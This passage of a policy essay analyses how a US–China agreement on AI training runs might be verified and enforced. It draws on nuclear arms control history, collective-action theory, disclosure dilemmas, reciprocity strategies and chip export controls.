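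Nuclear testing was a long-running example. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The problem was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters did the opposite. *Politics of verification*, a Cold War paper, found that both camps exaggerated about Soviet compliance in general. Almost all the relevant facts were secret, so the public couldn't judge who was right.

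*The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) is harsher about the opponents. From 1982 to 1990, Washington and Moscow renegotiated how to verify two treaties on nuclear explosions that neither had ratified but both had observed since 1977. According to Van Der Vink and Paine, people who wanted testing to continue misrepresented the uncertainties of American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. Motives are hard to prove, but Gallagher's study contains one piece of evidence for this account. The Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not an American priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily.

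Negotiators share this decision with other parts of their governments. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, intelligence agencies tell the Senate how confident they are of detecting cheating, and the armed forces can insist on keeping inspectors away from their computers. Suppose that inspecting commercial data centres would catch 80% of large undeclared training runs, and that adding military sites would raise this to 95%. If the Senate's sceptics demand 90% and the armed forces refuse to open their sites, no agreement can satisfy both, even though each demand is reasonable by itself and both groups may be acting in good faith.

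If engineers improve the commercial checks until they catch 90%, honest sceptics should be satisfied, but opponents of the treaty can ask for 95%. Daley expects similar disputes over how small a hidden run the monitors must find, how fast they must find it, and how they should add up the parts of a run split across several companies. He warns that some of these demands will be attempts to kill the agreement disguised as engineering requirements. Opponents have the advantage because they can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

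*Locked Down* (Leicht) argues that control of American AI policy is moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, which have the most secrets to protect. Those agencies are probably better than anyone else at judging whether a rival is cheating. But they are used to collecting information without giving any back, which prepares them poorly for a reciprocal agreement. China's ministries, army and Party leadership presumably have similar disputes over control, but outsiders see very little of them. An American negotiator may therefore not know whether a Chinese refusal reflects settled policy or one general's objection.

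### When the sceptics are right

An objection can be right even if earlier ones were made in bad faith. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, told an interviewer in 2010 that the difficulty of verification should make both liberals and conservatives cautious about arms control (*Wellen and Ford*). The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme strongly supports his view. The delay that Van Der Vink and Paine criticise also had benefits, because by their own account the talks produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance.

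One of the soundest doubts about an AI agreement is whether its threshold will stay low enough. The invented data centre discussed earlier can't account for 1.6 million chip-hours in a quarter, under an agreement that covers training runs of 5 million or more. When the agreement starts, that is too little time to hide such a run. But if better methods halve the computing needed to train the same model each year, a developer will need only 1.25 million chip-hours after two years, and the unexplained time at this one site will be enough. A senator who raised this in the ratification debate would be pointing to a real defect, and the right response would be to lower the threshold regularly, even though that means closer monitoring.

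In practice, such a doubt is hard to tell from a pretext. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance which kinds of cheating the system must catch, and then let independent teams try to cheat in those ways. The testers should disclose who pays them, repeat each other's work and state how uncertain their results are. A panel that both sides trust could handle the most sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions, to avoid showing others how to evade the system. Sceptics would then have to state their standard before they saw the results, and would need new evidence to demand a higher one later. If either government distrusts the panel, however, the same argument will start again about its membership.

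Gallagher's remedy starts earlier, with who designs the checks. She found that the superpowers' adversarial style of verification, in which each side tries to catch the other, increased the temptation to cheat and to spy. She wanted them to make more verification decisions jointly and to aim at reassurance as well as deterrence. Her later paper, *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, argues more generally that treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilise deterrence neglects the quality of relations between the powers. For AI, that would mean bringing the companies, security agencies and sceptical legislators into the joint tests before the treaty is drafted. Some of them would use this to obstruct, but they could also obstruct a finished treaty, when negotiators would have much less room to repair it.

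## What changes when many states must take part?

Even if the United States and China settled all their domestic disputes over verification, a dangerous AI system could still appear in a third country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. An agreement that must last longer than that needs other countries to take part, but many of them could benefit from it without joining or contributing.

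### Who pays for a benefit that everyone shares?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group with a common interest won't act on it unless its members have an individual incentive or are compelled to. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) explains that everyone in a large group gains from the shared good whether or not they contribute, and that no single contribution is enough to secure it. Small groups do better because each contribution makes a visible difference, and because they can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties for individual members.

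Suppose 20 states would all be safer if inspectors looked for forbidden training runs. Each inspection team costs 10 units a year, and each extra team finds less than the one before. Two of the states are large AI powers with more to lose.

| Team | Gain to each of 2 large states | Gain to each of 18 small states | Gain to all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2 | 60 |
| Second | 6 | 1 | 30 |
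| Third | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.25 | 7.5 |

Together, the 20 states should pay for three teams, because each of the three is worth more than 10 to them in total. No small state would pay for even one. A large state acting alone would pay for the first team, which is worth 12 to it, but not for the second. If the two large states split the cost, they would pay for two teams, still one too few, because the third is worth only 6 to them jointly.

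Even the first team may be slow to arrive, because each large state has reason to wait for the other to pay for it. A large state that pays gains 2, while one that lets the other pay gains 12. Once the large states do pay, the small ones are protected for free, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) presented evidence of this pattern from NATO and the United Nations, where the larger members paid more than their proportional share. Zeckhauser later gave the example of Saudi Arabia, the largest producer in the oil cartel OPEC, which bore more than its share of the production cuts needed to keep prices high.

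The example is too pessimistic about AI in one respect. Washington and Beijing would collect much of this evidence anyway, for their own security, and paying for inspectors would give them influence over which countries the inspectors visit. Money is more likely to run short for routine work in places that neither power fears, such as checking the chip inventory of a mid-sized data centre in a neutral country. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem. Hibbs (2012) reported in *Intel Inside* that their agency's members were unwilling to give it bigger budgets to keep track of growing nuclear activity.

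### Total effort, best effort and the weakest member

No world government exists to make states join a treaty or comply with it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore studies self-enforcing treaties, in which each state prefers joining to staying out, and complying to cheating, given what the others do. In Barrett's 1994 model of environmental treaties, such an agreement has many members only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway. When cooperation would achieve a great deal, states are too tempted to stay out and leave the effort to others. A long list of signatories on an AI treaty might therefore mean only that the treaty requires very little.

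The temptation also depends on whose effort determines the outcome. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on everyone's total effort, the best single effort, or the weakest member's effort.

| What decides the result | A familiar case | The AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Paying for inspectors; slowing AI on average | Each state leaves the work to others |
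| Best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Inventing a secure monitoring device | Rivals may not trust the inventor |
| Weakest member | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping a forbidden system from existing anywhere | One state's lapse undoes everyone's restraint |

Which of these rows AI restraint belongs in depends on the danger. If the danger is too many accidents at AI companies everywhere, every careful country helps a little, and the outcome depends on total effort. If the danger is a single system that could escape control and harm the whole world, the outcome depends on the least careful country able to build one.

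Safety is fragile when it depends on every state preventing forbidden training runs. Suppose that 20 states have enough chips for such a run, and each independently has a 95% chance of preventing one on its territory. The chance that all 20 succeed is only 36%. If only five states have enough chips, the chance is 77%. Limiting the number of states with enough chips can therefore reduce the risk more than improving every state's inspectorate.

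It also matters which state improves. If 19 states each have a 99% chance of success and the twentieth has a 50% chance, the agreement has a 41% chance of holding. Raising the twentieth state's chance to 99% increases this to 82%, while making one of the others perfect adds less than half a percentage point. So the richer members would have a selfish reason to pay for the twentieth state's regulators.

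A state that fears the danger has little reason to neglect its own controls, since a lapse would endanger it along with everyone else. The problem is a state that doubts the danger or expects to profit from having looser rules than its neighbours.

### Chip makers, data-centre hosts and open models

The countries that make advanced chips are the easiest group to organise because there are few of them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in the production of AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, the nuclear goods that exporters already control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A handful of governments could therefore keep track of nearly all new advanced chips. Taiwan is the most important manufacturer, but including it would be awkward because Beijing would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state.

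There are more countries that host data centres, and their interests differ. A host earns money from foreign customers and may know little about what they compute. It could attract more customers by asking them fewer questions, which would put pressure on other hosts to do the same. Inspectors would also see the work of customers from countries that had no say in whether the host admitted inspectors.

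The lower an agreement sets its compute threshold, the more countries it has to cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 chips can reach the ban's threshold in 29 days. The same chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶. The stricter limit keeps developers further from danger, but it also means that any country with a modest data centre could be the agreement's weakest member.

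Open-weight models add to the problem because their developers can't take them back. Anyone who downloads one can copy it, remove its safeguards or train it further. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

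Because the gap is so small, even a country without a strong AI industry of its own could now be the weakest member. If the two powers had halted training in early December, outsiders with enough chips could have started from a model only about three months behind the public frontier. Training an existing model further usually takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so monitors would have to look for smaller training runs in more places.

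The gap probably exaggerates what outsiders could achieve alone, since followers learn from leaders. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would lag about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. The most advanced open-weight models also come from China, and the best American one was about six months behind the closed frontier, so the Chinese and American governments could together stop most new open-weight releases at that level. But every open-weight model released before they agree gives all outsiders a more advanced starting point.

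### Why might a state that has seen cheating stay silent?

Suppose an American spy learns that a data centre in a third country is training a forbidden model. If Washington tells the other members, they may be able to stop the training, but the data centre's owners may also identify the spy. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. A state faces one when exposing a violation would benefit it but would also help others adapt in ways that harm it.

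After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian forces adapted by going back and destroying the evidence. The United States won much support in 1962 by publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but an internal memo the next year warned that the Soviets now knew which mistakes to avoid. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme, but they kept the information secret.

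Carnegie and Carson explain that removing the sensitive details from an accusation makes it less believable. The accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, so other governments will suspect manipulation if they can't see the details. Sharing the details only with close allies protects the source better than sharing them widely, but it persuades too few governments. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear violation, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board.

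A state may also stay silent about a violation to keep other states from committing their own. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson model a well-informed state that wants everyone to keep the rules. It sees that state A has broken them and must decide whether to tell state B, which doesn't know. B might respond by breaking the rules too, either because A's weapons now threaten it or because it realises violations are more common than it thought and so expects less disgrace for its own.

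Suppose the informed state gains 10 from each state's compliance and loses 1 if it hides a violation. Its best choice then depends on how A and B would react.

- If A would back down under pressure, publicity is worth 20, because both states end up complying.
- If A won't back down but B would comply regardless, publicity is worth 10 and silence 9.
- If A won't back down and B would copy it, publicity is worth 0 and silence 9.

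A state has reason to stay silent only in the last case. Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with 13 secret nuclear programmes that the United States knew about. American officials concealed what they knew in the five cases where they thought the country would not give way and others might follow it (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990). In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's weapons that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

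The model's fit with all 13 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. Carnegie and Carson count a violation as publicised even if American officials only told some other governments privately, and they accept that several motives could explain the silence about Pakistan. They also left out Yugoslavia because key documents remain secret. The internal papers on Israel are better evidence, because they show officials weighing the dangers the model describes.

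Both dangers could be greater with AI. Members of a new agreement would have little experience of each other's compliance, so one exposed violation could greatly change their expectations. A forbidden model might also threaten all of them at once. If a government learned that another country had already finished and copied such a model, it might conclude that nobody could reverse the violation and that publicizing it would only restart the race. Yet once members suspect that the best-informed state hides violations, they are no longer reassured when it reports none.

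### Giving evidence in confidence

To remedy the first kind of silence, Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence to a few officials there, who store it securely, compare it with other sources and publish only their conclusions. Almost half of the international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some arrangement for protecting sensitive information.

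Suppose, using invented numbers, that exposing the forbidden training run in the third country is worth 10 to the United States, and that losing its spy would be a loss of 20. It therefore won't go public. A conclusion from a trusted body might be worth slightly less, say 8, because some members will doubt evidence they can't see. If the chance of a leak is 10%, the expected loss is 2, so sharing the evidence with the body brings a net gain of 6. Sharing remains worthwhile until the chance of a leak reaches 40%, so the body needs to be good at keeping secrets but not perfect.

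The best evidence that this works comes from the IAEA. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the agency began to accept intelligence from its members about one another. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from their theory. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy, because the Cold War ended and the agency gained stronger inspection powers in the same decade.

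National intelligence agencies and international inspectors also need each other. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, notes that national agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international bodies have the legitimacy to inspect the site. American intelligence helped the IAEA insist on visiting additional sites in Iran, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book.

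However, states choose what to share, and they seldom report their friends. According to the review, American intelligence led the agency to scrutinize Iran more closely, while American allies such as Pakistan received less scrutiny. Pakistan has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency also had less right to investigate it. Russian diplomats complained of "intelligence-driven" inspections, and Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of using the agency to intrude into other states' national security affairs.

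Hibbs describes two further weaknesses. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document about Iran's nuclear work to the press, probably after the agency had examined it. States also degrade photographs before handing them over, which protects their methods but makes the pictures harder to authenticate. An agency that depends on such evidence must be willing to reject it. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine, which greatly improved the agency's reputation.

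### What this means for an AI secretariat

Daley's joint secretariat would be poorly suited to receiving intelligence about either of the governments running it. The United States won't share a secret about a Chinese data centre with an office where Chinese officials work. One interviewee told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to break into some of the organisation's systems. The arrangement was still useful because it kept everyone else out. In an AI agreement, most of the intelligence would be about those few states.

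The secretariat would be better suited to tips about third countries, whose violations both powers may want to stop. For accusations against each other, the two powers would need either a small vetting team from countries they both trust or evidence from monitoring equipment that needs no protection because both already know about it.

A tip is also safer if the secretariat never has to mention it. Inspectors could use the tip to choose a site, gather their own evidence there and publish only that. If they already checked 30 randomly chosen data centres a month, they could add the suspected one without revealing why. This would work for AI only if the data centre had kept reliable records of its computing.

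Accused states need protection for their secrets as well. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its companies' costs, and the European Union couldn't tell whether South Korea was hiding subsidies or protecting business secrets. A government accused of a forbidden training run could be in the same position if it had to show a company's unreleased model to prove its innocence. The secretariat would need rules for examining such proof in confidence, and it would need them before any state was accused.

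States are unlikely to let a secretariat run its own spies. Carnegie and Carson point out that governments see intelligence collection as central to their sovereignty and fear that an international body might use it against them. But the secretariat needn't rely only on tips from member states. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, the IAEA's file on a country may also contain the country's own reports, inspection results, commercial satellite images and trade data. An AI secretariat could build a similar file from chip sales and electricity records, which would make it harder for one well-informed member to decide whom the secretariat investigates.

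Even a neutral, skilled body that establishes the facts can't control what governments do with them. Brundage wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, while bombs were falling on Iran, that hardly anyone doubted the nuclear agency's main conclusions about the country.

### What could bring outsiders in?

Members of an agreement can deny outsiders some benefits, even though they can't exclude them from a safer world. The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries form a climate club, whose members would cut their emissions and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and Barrett considers these restrictions an important reason for its success. An AI club could reserve advanced chips, cloud computing or its best models for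 members.

Suppose a small state earns 6 units a year by hosting computing for customers who want to avoid scrutiny. If it joins the club, it loses that income and pays 1 for monitoring, but gains access to chips worth 10. Joining therefore leaves it with 9, compared with 6 outside, so it joins. But if smugglers can supply half of those chips anyway, staying out is worth 11, and it stays out. The club's ability to attract members therefore depends on how well it can keep its benefits from non-members. It can't offer privileged access to an open-weight model that everyone has downloaded, and a country shut out for long enough may build its own chip industry.

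Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions after checking that each country's regulators enforce common standards. Members could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and ban chip sales to those countries. The proposal draws on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

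Certification would expose fewer secrets, because foreigners would inspect a country's regulator more than its data centres. But other states would have to trust that regulator. A government that wanted to cheat could inspect its private companies rigorously while exempting a secret state project, and a scheme for civilian AI wouldn't cover military work. Members would also hesitate to withdraw a certificate from the United States or China, since cutting off trade with either would hurt them badly.

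*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* applies the idea to chips alone. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. That is simpler than judging every product with AI in its supply chain, and the small number of chip makers would help. The paper says its case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important. Open-weight models that outsiders can improve cheaply would weaken it in the same way.

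Rewards could attract some states that resent threats. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear agency helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology, and that the chemical weapons agency does the same for peaceful chemistry. But such help may build up the capability the agreement is trying to limit. *Controlling the Bomb*, a critique by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, warned that nuclear assistance could improve the capacity of a country like Iraq to produce material for weapons.

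AI makes this easier to avoid in one way, because a member could give poorer countries access to a powerful model on its own servers without giving them the weights or the chips, and could withdraw access if they broke the rules. But those countries would then depend on a foreign supplier that might read their doctors' and officials' questions. Many would prefer an open-weight model that nobody could switch off, even if it were slightly worse.

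Olson's reasoning supports starting with a small group of states, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes this approach. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. In the draft, the two powers' influence is expected to bring in most other countries, with security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements. Countries that still refused would face economic sanctions. A council of two can also change the rules faster than a conference of 190 governments.

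A council of two states could change the rules quickly, but it would have less legitimacy than a broader body. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22. Under a council of two, a country such as India or France would have to open its data centres under rules it hadn't helped write. It might reasonably ask for a vote first, but each country given a vote would make quick changes harder.

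The core states would also have to agree on which outsiders to press. The United States may be reluctant to threaten an ally that hosts American data centres, and China may be reluctant to threaten a partner that buys Chinese technology. If each shields its own partners and reports only the other's, countries with a powerful protector will escape scrutiny, and a developer could hide a forbidden training run in one of them.

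## How can an exchange be fair between unequal rivals?

The United States and China would have to agree on what each gives the other before a council of the two could ask anything of other countries. Diplomats usually call for reciprocity, meaning each side's cooperation depends on the other's. Reciprocity can take several forms, which would lead to quite different exchanges of monitoring data.

### Matching, copying and going first

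In *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equal value. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners may be a whole group, nobody measures equivalence strictly, and members contribute largely from a sense of obligation.

Under specific reciprocity, the United States might hand over the computing logs of one data centre on the day China did the same. This needs little trust, because each side sees what it is getting. Incident reports are better suited to diffuse reciprocity, in which exchanges don't have to match one for one. Accidents don't happen in equal numbers, and a country that has had three shouldn't wait for its rival to have three before giving a warning. But diffuse reciprocity relies on a sense of obligation that these two governments hardly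 have.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made a simple form of specific reciprocity famous. A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, gives the condition for it to hold in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against a rival that plays tit for tat, a state can do no better than play it too if the weight it gives the next round, relative to the present one, is at least as large as both of these fractions:

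*(T − R) ÷ (T − P) and (T − R) ÷ (R − S)*

*T* is the payoff for cheating alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual cheating and *S* for cooperating alone. With the payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 1 and 0), both fractions equal one third. Monthly exchanges pass this test more easily than yearly ones, because a government discounts next month less than next year.

Tit for tat works badly when the players misread each other. Suppose Beijing mistakes a late American log for a refusal and withholds its own. Washington then withholds the next one, and the two take turns punishing each other, averaging 2 points per round instead of 3. If each side sends data monthly and officials misread 2% of the deliveries, there is a 38% chance of at least one mistake in the first year. A strategy of never cooperating again after one refusal does worse still, and it came 52nd out of 62 in Axelrod's second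 computer tournament.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss two ways to maintain reciprocity when mistakes occur. Generosity means letting some apparent violations go unpunished, and contrition means accepting punishment for one's own mistake without retaliating. In a data exchange, states could allow a grace period for late logs and require each side to ask for an explanation before withholding data. The grace period would have to be short because a state could exploit it to cheat.

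The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one side should go first. Under his scheme, GRIT, a government announces a conciliatory step, invites a response, and takes a bigger step if it gets one. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step must be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Under Osgood's rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the government also keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't respond at once. One misread signal therefore does less damage than under tit for tat, but a rival can benefit for longer without reciprocating.

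President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963 is the usual example. Five days later Khrushchev ordered an end to strategic bomber production, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a hotline. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The Soviets had begun to offer steps of their own, West Germany objected, and Washington feared losing control of the process.

It is unclear how far this tests Osgood's method. According to the Belfer Center, Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and the reciprocal steps continued under President Johnson. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled that the president had planned nothing beyond the speech. The episode shows that a one-sided step can draw a quick response, even from a rival that was then resisting inspections.

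### Equal visits, equal confidence or equal cost?

Even with goodwill, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as equal. Suppose the leader in AI has 40 data centres like the 10,000-chip one described earlier, and the laggard has ten. The laggard is more secretive, so each inspection does it 3 units of harm by exposing secrets, compared with 1 for the leader. One site in each country hides forbidden work, and inspectors choose sites at random.

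| Standard | Visits to leader / laggard | Chance of finding the site | Cost to leader / laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 4 / 4 | 10% / 40% | 4 / 12 |
| Equal confidence | 16 / 4 | 40% / 40% | 16 / 12 |
| Equal cost | 12 / 4 | 30% / 40% | 12 / 12 |

Equal numbers of visits suited Washington and Moscow because their arsenals were about the same size. In the example, the same rule would place three times the leader's burden on the laggard and give it a quarter of the leader's chance of catching a violation. Only the host knows how much a visit burdens it, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate, so equal burdens would be hard to arrange even though they sound fairer.

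Equal confidence is probably the best of the three, because both sides can count sites and test equipment. It would still be hard to win support for in Washington, where senators would see four Chinese inspections in the United States for every American inspection in China. Information from outside the agreement could narrow the difference, since a more open country already reveals some of what inspectors would look for. If Chinese analysts could rule out 20 of the 40 American sites from building permits and news reports, eight visits to the rest would give the same 40% chance.

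The same difficulty arises in compute accounting. If 1.6 million chip-hours went unexplained at every site, as in the earlier example, the leader's 40 sites would leave enough for twelve forbidden runs and the laggard's ten sites enough for three. To leave no more room for cheating than the laggard, the leader would have to account for 98% of its computing, compared with the laggard's 93%.

How much a state gives up also depends on what an inspection exposes. A state that is behind may fear visits that reveal how few chips it has, and the leader may fear tests that reveal how its best model works. China's most advanced open-weight models are already public, so it gives away less by letting Americans test them than an American company would by opening a closed model to testing. A package could therefore be fair overall even if the two sides' concessions were unequal on every item.

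### A leader that shares and a laggard that abstains

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an exchange in which the two sides make different kinds of concessions. The leader shares some of its knowledge, and the laggard gives up the race for a more dangerous technology.

Two states collect discoveries about ordinary AI. Any new discovery might be the one that produces transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that ends the race, and nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. Each period goes as follows:

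1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery produces TAI, the winner gains something in every later period and the loser loses something.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

In the main worked case, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that alone has it, and 0.45 per period to each state once both have it. Shared discoveries cause no new accidents, because the leader has already tested them.

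Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader keeps the final discovery and reaches TAI first. The pact therefore prevents accidents that the laggard's research could cause, but the leader still develops the dangerous technology.

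In the worked example, research has a 40% chance of yielding a discovery each period, and each discovery by the leader has a 10% chance of producing TAI. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth -4. Each state that does research inflicts expected accident losses of 0.25 on both states. The laggard saves 1.25 per period by staying out of the race, and still gets the leader's older knowledge. If the leader refuses to share, it keeps an extra 0.45 per period, but the laggard starts racing again.

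With these numbers, the laggard's chance of winning a race is about 35% if it is one discovery behind, 24% if it is two behind and 17% if it is three behind. The laggard prefers to race if the gap is one, and the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing if the gap is three or more. Both keep the pact only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

The effect appears when ordinary AI is moderately valuable. If it is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up the race with or without a deal. Both states race whatever the gap if it is worth a great deal. Ordinary AI is already very valuable, so the real rivalry may fit this last case, but nobody knows how to convert the value of today's products into the model's units.

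Higher stakes can make a deal possible. In the worked case, if the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the deal doesn't hold at any gap between the rivals. The laggard would accept however far behind it was, but the leader doesn't fear defeat enough to make concessions in exchange for certain victory. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, a larger prize only makes racing more attractive, because neither country can compensate the other for dropping out.

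Money often can't replace shared knowledge in this bargain. If the leader pays the laggard to stop racing, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before then. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying even sooner. Each keeps planning to quit before the other, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to retaliate. In some other cases, though, only payments work.

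Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can hold without complete monitoring. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if there is an accident. Secret research isn't worthwhile if TAI is far off or accidents are severe, since the laggard receives the leader's knowledge anyway. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. The pact can hold here too, but an honest leader whose research goes badly for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating. Stafford and Trager still expect real governments to need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

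Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of weapons technology, but countries without nuclear weapons objected to being excluded without getting anything in return. The treaty promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the historian Dane Swango's objection that the United States was not committed to providing such help when it ratified the treaty, and that it also helped states that had not joined. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a state more likely to seek weapons.

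The treaty is also an awkward precedent for the United States and China, because it was mainly a bargain between strong states and weaker ones, some of which received security guarantees. The two main rivals of the time kept their arsenals. A Chinese government that accepted Stafford and Trager's pact would be agreeing to let the United States reach the decisive technology first, with no promise about what would happen afterwards. The United States also has less knowledge to offer than Stafford and Trager assume in their model, since Chinese developers already learn much of it by following American work.

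### What could Washington and Beijing trade?

The United States and China each have safety knowledge the other could use. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Some instructions for detecting a dangerous ability would also help someone build it. Sheehan would therefore weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability, and thinks one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is probably worth giving to an adversary. In return, Chinese regulators could explain how they manage to register and test models without slowing the industry much.

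A state can't take back knowledge it has shared. Harack and colleagues expect the sender's fear of misuse to remain the main limit on transfers of knowledge and chips, even after five years of work on verification. Market access is easier to withdraw. Each government could admit the other country's AI products if their makers shared test results with both governments. But both have security reasons to restrict access to their markets.

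China wants chips most, and the United States guards them most closely. Sheehan argues that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials want looser chip controls in return for doing more on safety, because half-hearted concessions on safety won't make AI safe. That is a good argument against loosening controls in exchange for promises to be careful. It applies less well to monitoring data, since an inspector can count chips just as accurately when the host is reluctant.

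### Are chip controls leverage?

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule on renting advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The forbidden run in the earlier example would take about nine months on 750 chips, so the rule covers much smaller operations than a warning agreement would.

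People who see the controls as leverage can cite the renting as evidence of how much Chinese companies want these chips. Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, which produced the statement on military AI.

But the chips that Washington is willing to sell seem to give it little bargaining power. In January it began to consider licences for the H200 case by case, under conditions including testing in the United States and customer checks, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" that followed to China's effort to build its own chips, The Straits Times reports. He also thinks China is many years behind. The conditions and the fear of losing the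 supply later may also have deterred buyers. Offering more H200s would therefore probably secure few inspections, while offering better chips would strengthen the rival that the controls are meant to hold back.

The opposing view is that the controls lead China to distrust American commitments. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). Beijing had reacted similarly in September 2025, when Washington extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies a few weeks before the two presidents were due to meet. China's Commerce Ministry called that step "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*).

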